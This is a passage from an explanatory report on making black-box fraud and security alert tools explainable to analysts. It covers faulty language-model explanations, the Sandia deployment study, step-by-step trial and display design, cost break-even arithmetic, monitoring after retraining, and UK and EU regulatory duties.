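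| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

If errors on the three inputs were independent, all three directions would be right in about 96% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations but only 36% of GPT-4o mini's. A bank that picks a small model to save money or keep data on its own machines could get explanations that are wrong more often.

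In 86% of the wrong directions, the language model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases by treating longer experience as a sign of greater loyalty. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the direction of the most important input was right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the person's sex from the language model would not fix this error, because the experience figure triggers it.

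The same thing could happen with fraud alerts. If a customer's long record of foreign payments lowers the fraud score, a language model whose input shows that the payment triggered an alert may still list the record as suspicious. The analyst would find this easy to believe because it sounds like something a fraud expert might say.

These errors are easier to catch than errors in a free-form summary, because the correct values are already in a table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract each input's rank, direction and value from the prose, compares them with the SHAP table, and sends any mismatch back for correction. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a similar extractor, which read 94 of 100 manually checked explanations entirely correctly. This kind of check can confirm that the prose matches the SHAP values, but it would not catch a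 mistake in the values themselves.

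## How can an organisation turn a deployed black-box tool into a grey-box one?

Analysts may not use explanations that are added to a working tool. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a live deployment that failed for this reason. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, gave eleven security analysts TreeSHAP explanations for a model that classified files as malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers logged 36 days of work before the change and 43 days after it. Over the whole period, the model triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. The analysts opened an older type of explanation for two of the nine alerts promoted before the change, and the new type for two of the eight promoted afterwards.

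Part of the problem was that the explanations were in a menu in a different program from the incident-tracking dashboard, where analysts saw the model's verdict and made their decisions. Some analysts said they didn't use the explanations because they had missed the researchers' one-day training session. Analysts also had little need for the explanations. Their job was to judge the file, which they could examine directly, and working out why one of several detectors had flagged it was an extra step.

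The paper also reports that accuracy did not improve, but this result is less reliable than the finding of low use. Analysts opened only four explanations, too few to show an improvement, and the logs recorded only whether they agreed with the model, not whether they were right.

### The steps, in order

The steps below start with cheap checks so that an organisation can find out whether analysts need an explanation before it pays for a display.

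| Step | Who leads | Result that should stop or redirect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and its costs | Head of fraud operations, with finance | Nobody can name a decision that an explanation might change |
| 2. Measure analysts with the data only and with the score | An evaluator from outside the project | The score makes decisions worse, or is badly calibrated |
| 3. Try a readable model | Data scientists | The readable model is accurate enough to replace the tool |
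| 4. Choose what to show from analysts' questions | Analysts, with a designer | The answers lie in other records, not in the model |
| 5. Test fidelity on real cases | A data scientist who did not build the explanations | Explanations of flagged cases miss a limit set in advance |
| 6. Build the display | Designer and developers, with analysts | Analysts misread it or have to leave their main window |
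| 7. Run a trial | The evaluator from step 2 | Total costs are higher than with the score alone, or real explanations do no better than placebos |
| 8. Release in stages | Operations manager | Losses, handling times or complaints pass agreed limits |
| 9. Monitor after each retraining | The model's named owner | Calibration or fidelity fails |

The first step is to estimate the cost of each kind of error, because the later steps depend on it. A bank must put a price on a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked customer before it can choose between a readable model and an opaque one, or decide whether a trial succeeded.

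The baseline in step 2 shows whether the score is worth explaining. If analysts do better without the score, the bank should repair or withdraw it, since a good explanation would only make a harmful score more persuasive. Security teams also need to test any new way of ranking alerts against the severity labels that their software already assigns, as Ndichu and colleagues recommend. They also recommend measuring results over whole shifts, because analysts' decisions may get worse as they tire.

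The first step is to train an interpretable model, because it could make work on explanations unnecessary. The ICO advises organisations that process data about people's behaviour, which would include payment histories, to prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes. It accepts an opaque model if the organisation has thought through the risks and has suitable tools for explaining it. A bank that bought its tool can still train an interpretable model on its own payments and their outcomes, then compare the two.

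For step 4, a designer can sit with analysts while they clear real alerts, and write down each question they ask and where they look for the answer. If most questions are about the customer's old phones, the bank needs a link to the device history more than it needs SHAP.

The same exercise may reveal a different audience. At Sandia, the researchers then interviewed three people who maintained the model. Their work included finding its mistakes and choosing new training examples, so they had more reason than the analysts to ask how it worked. All three said the display lacked the model's confidence, which they considered the most important figure after the verdict. They also found the list of the top ten features confusing because it left out the combined weight of all the others.

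The organisation should test whether explanations match the model's behaviour before showing them to analysts, because a clear presentation can make a wrong explanation more convincing. If a vendor owns the model, the contract has to allow enough queries for these tests and require notice of every update.

### Building the display

Herm derives four design principles for such tools from earlier research and interviews with developers and end-users. The last column shows how they apply to the fraud example.

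| Principle | Features | On the fraud analyst's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Global explanations, mainly for developers | Technical information and performance figures | The fraud rate at this score and the tool's known limits, with technical details on a separate page |
| Local explanations, for both groups | Input data, background information, past decisions, alternatives and what-if scenarios | The device history, similar closed cases, and the score with a domestic address |
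| An interface that suits the user | Suitable charts, adjustable detail, and grouped explanations | One sentence first, with the attributions a click away |
| Attention to psychological and emotional factors | A choice of charts and written explanations, to reduce stress and mental effort | Plain words beside each chart |

Herm and co-authors tested the principles by building a tool for two German organisations that predicts whether a weld in a plastic water pipe will be strong enough. The tool has five dashboards, some for end-users and some for developers. In eight interviews, four with each group, interviewees were mostly positive, though one end-user found the dashboard complex at first and recommended a short introduction. The experts also rated the principles favourably. But nobody measured whether the tool improved decisions about welds, so the principles are more useful as a checklist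 for designers than as evidence that a design works.

The checklist also needs adapting for analysts. Herm puts performance figures among the explanations for developers, but a fraud analyst needs at least the fraud rate at each score. Herm's evaluation also linked adjustable detail mainly to developers, whereas participants in Rajhans's security experiment did best with a layered display. A bank can find out whether adjustable detail helps its own analysts by watching them use a prototype.

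For the alert scored 0.85, a layered screen might work like this:

1. The analyst first sees the payment, the score and its record: "About 65 in 100 past alerts with this score were fraud."
2. Beside the score is one reason, "new device with a foreign address", with links to the device history and the customer's recent contact with the bank.
3. A click opens the attributions with their starting score, and the two changes that would have kept the payment out of the queue.
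4. A warning appears without a click if a field is blank, the explanation fits badly, or the customer belongs to a group for which the tool is unreliable.

The warning has to be on the first layer because an analyst has no reason to click on an explanation that looks normal.

The wording of an explanation matters too. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation* (Tolay, 2026) gives the example of a security camera that starts sending connection requests to many destinations. An administrator can act on that description, but not on a high weight for a feature with a technical name. The paper is a proposal without measurements, but it also notes that explanations take computing time, so designers have to decide which alerts need one.

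Waiting two seconds for each explanation adds up to 33 minutes a day if there are 1,000 alerts. The software can avoid this delay by calculating each explanation as soon as the alert enters the queue. This works easily for TreeSHAP, but a method that needs thousands of queries may fall behind on a busy day. If it does, the screen should still show the payment and the score, with a note that the explanation is not ready, because an empty panel could look as if the model had found nothing suspicious.

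### Training analysts

Training has to come before the trial, or the trial will partly measure how unfamiliar analysts are with the screen. The most useful training material is a set of closed cases with known outcomes. It should include some where the explanation is faithful but the score is wrong, such as the honest customer who moved abroad and the payment that scored only 0.20 because the device field was blank.

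The trainer can then check understanding with a question such as "What would this alert have scored with a domestic address?" The correct answer is 0.35. An analyst who answers 0.55 has subtracted the Shapley value from the score. If several analysts make this mistake, the designer should change the screen rather than have the trainer repeat the lesson.

### A template for the trial

| Element | What to do | Reason |
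|---|---|---|
| Cases | Use past alerts, old enough for most fraud complaints to have arrived | Most outcomes are known, and no customer is at risk |
| Frequency | Keep fraud as common as it is in the real queue | The score keeps its usual meaning |
| Conditions | Compare the score alone, the score with a real explanation, and the score with a placebo | The placebo shows whether the content of the explanation matters |
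| Order | Give every analyst all three conditions, in random order and with randomly assigned cases | Practice and easy cases don't favour one condition |
| Main outcome | Add the cost of wrong decisions to the cost of staff time | A missed fraud and a blocked customer do different amounts of harm |
| Other outcomes | Count how often analysts follow right and wrong scores, and how often they escalate | Greater trust in the tool can look like better judgement |
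| Size and stopping point | Fix both in advance | Nobody can stop the trial at a moment that happens to look good |

A placebo explanation could list randomly chosen inputs with their true values for that payment. It should look exactly like the real explanation and contain no false facts, because analysts would spot those. Placebos should be used in a trial on past cases, where they can't affect customers.

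Testing each condition in a separate block is statistically less neat than randomising the condition for every alert, but it reduces the risk that analysts who keep seeing useless explanations will start to ignore the good ones. Three conditions can come in six orders, so a team of six or twelve can use each order equally often. The evaluator can also compare only the first blocks, which analysts complete before seeing any other condition.

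Payments that the bank blocked produce no fraud complaint, so an investigator may have to establish separately whether they were fraudulent. Leaving these payments out would remove many of the most suspicious cases.

Keeping the real frequency is much harder in cyber security. Ndichu and colleagues cite a security operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would contain one attack on average, so a condition with 500 alerts would most likely contain none. The evaluator can add known past attacks but should report those results separately, because analysts who see an attack every hour will be more vigilant than usual.

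### Does the extra time pay for itself?

In the second fraud experiment, analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with TreeSHAP than with the score alone. For a queue of 1,000 alerts a day, that comes to

1,000 × 16 seconds = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

About six of the 16 seconds came from a slightly higher rate of escalation, so part of this is a senior colleague's time. If staff time costs $45 an hour, the explanations cost $200 a day. By the retailer's estimates, approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300, and declining an honest one costs $80. The explanations therefore break even when

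300F + 80H = 200

where F is the number of extra frauds that analysts catch each day and H is the number of honest payments they no longer decline. Two extra frauds every three days would be enough, as would five fewer wrongly declined payments every two days. The sum leaves out the cost of building and running the display.

This is a low bar, but only for a bank that can add 4.4 hours of staff time. Suppose it can't. At 51.3 seconds each, the average with the score alone, 1,000 alerts take about 14.3 hours. At 67.3 seconds each, the same staff can review only 762, and the bank has to do something with the other 238. If it approves them all, and the fraud rate and error rates match those in the experiment, it will miss 17.6 frauds that analysts would have caught and avoid 24.3 mistaken refusals. The daily loss is

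(17.6 × $300) − (24.3 × $80) ≈ $3,300

To make up for that, analysts would have to catch about 11 more of the 114 frauds in the alerts they still review, raising their catch rate from 49% to 59%. Neither fraud experiment found an improvement that large.

The break-even point also determines how big the trial has to be. Each condition needs about 410 frauds, or 2,700 payments, to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 49% to 59% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a benefit of only two extra frauds caught every three days would take more than a million payments per condition. Both sample sizes ignore differences between analysts, which would raise them. A bank can therefore test for a large benefit but cannot practically confirm a small one.

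A layered display can, however, reduce the extra time analysts spend. If they open the explanation for only one alert in five, and each takes the same 16 seconds, the extra time falls to 53 minutes a day. This is the best argument for a layered display, provided that analysts open explanations for the alerts where an explanation helps.

### Releasing the change and hearing about errors

A release can start with a silent stage, in which the software calculates explanations for live alerts but doesn't show them to anyone. This reveals slow calculations and missing fields before they affect a decision. One team then uses the display for a few weeks, and the others follow if losses and handling times stay within the agreed limits. After the full release, the bank can keep a random 5% of alerts on the score-only screen to keep measuring the difference the explanations make. The operations manager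 needs to be able to switch off the explanations without switching off the tool.

Analysts will notice faults that no test covered, but they won't fill in long forms about them. The Sandia researchers sent a questionnaire of 16 items to all eleven analysts and got one reply. A button on the alert screen with a few choices would take seconds:

| Report | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| "This fact about the customer is wrong" | The team that maintains the data |
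| "The reason doesn't match the payment" | The developer of the explanations |
| "The tool missed something important" | The model's owner |

Someone should tell analysts what happened to their reports, or they will soon stop making them. The model's owner should also confirm the true outcome before adding a reported case to the training data, rather than rely on the analyst's decision. If the analyst followed a wrong score, training on that decision would reinforce the model's mistake.

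### Keeping records and monitoring the tool

When a customer complains months later, the bank has to know what the analyst saw, and it may be unable to recreate the screen. The model may have changed, LIME may draw a different sample, and a language model may word its account differently. For each alert, the record should therefore include:

- the input data as the model received them, the score and the version of the model
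- the explanation as displayed, with its method, baseline and any warnings or withheld entries
- which parts the analyst opened, what the analyst decided and why

Much of the usage data may already exist. The Sandia team added code to record clicks and mouse movements over the explanation, and took the rest from existing audit logs. It also replaced usernames with coded aliases, a sensible precaution if the purpose is to evaluate the display rather than the staff. Clicks show that someone opened an explanation, but not whether it influenced the decision.

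Retraining can change the reasons for an alert without changing the alert. If retraining swapped the separate effects of the device and the address in the example model, the same two payments would reach the queue with the same scores, but the screen would list the address first. A dashboard that tracks only alerts and scores would not show this change.

After each retraining, the model's owner should run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases, compare their scores and explanations, and repeat the calibration and fidelity tests on recent alerts. If a test fails, the bank should restore the previous version or hide the explanations until someone has fixed the problem. The bank should also tell analysts about any change in what they will see.

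### What UK and EU rules require

The UK ICO's guidance sets out good practice for complying with data protection law. It recommends that an organisation using a black box document why it chose one and tell the staff who use it that added explanations are incomplete. The organisation should also record how each update changes the outputs and make clear who is responsible for validating the explanations.

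Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people subject to a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement can generally get information about it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The ICO confirms that all of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. If an analyst approves every recommendation without looking, that may not count as meaningful involvement, so the record of what analysts opened and decided could also matter legally.

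The EU's AI Act sets more specific duties, but only for tools it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these tools so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of over-reliance, and override or stop them. It mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe any explanation method. Organisations that use high-risk tools must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work, keep logs for at least six months and inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty through their existing governance rules, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

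These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk tools already in use by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, though public authorities have separate arrangements. A new explanation panel seems less likely to count as such a change than a new model, but a bank should get legal advice before adding one.

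Many analysts' tools will stay outside the high-risk category even then. The legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* classes credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A recital on the same site excludes financial intelligence units' administrative analysis of money laundering from the law-enforcement category. The Act does not cover tools used exclusively for national security. But tools that help authorities decide whether to grant or reclaim public benefits are high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*. So are tools for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* notes that adding a fraud-detection function does not exempt them.

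Some EU duties already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain practices, including using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. The EU's data protection law also gives people a right to an intelligible explanation of some automated decisions, as the Austrian credit case confirmed.

Organisations that will have to comply in 2027 can prepare mostly by following good practice for any tool. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove anyone oversees a tool. The evidence it recommends includes a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, and a record of what happened when the tool behaved abnormally. The bank should also record what the tool is for, because the fraud exception depends on its purpose. If the lending department started using the fraud score to decide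 who gets a loan, the exception would no longer cover it.
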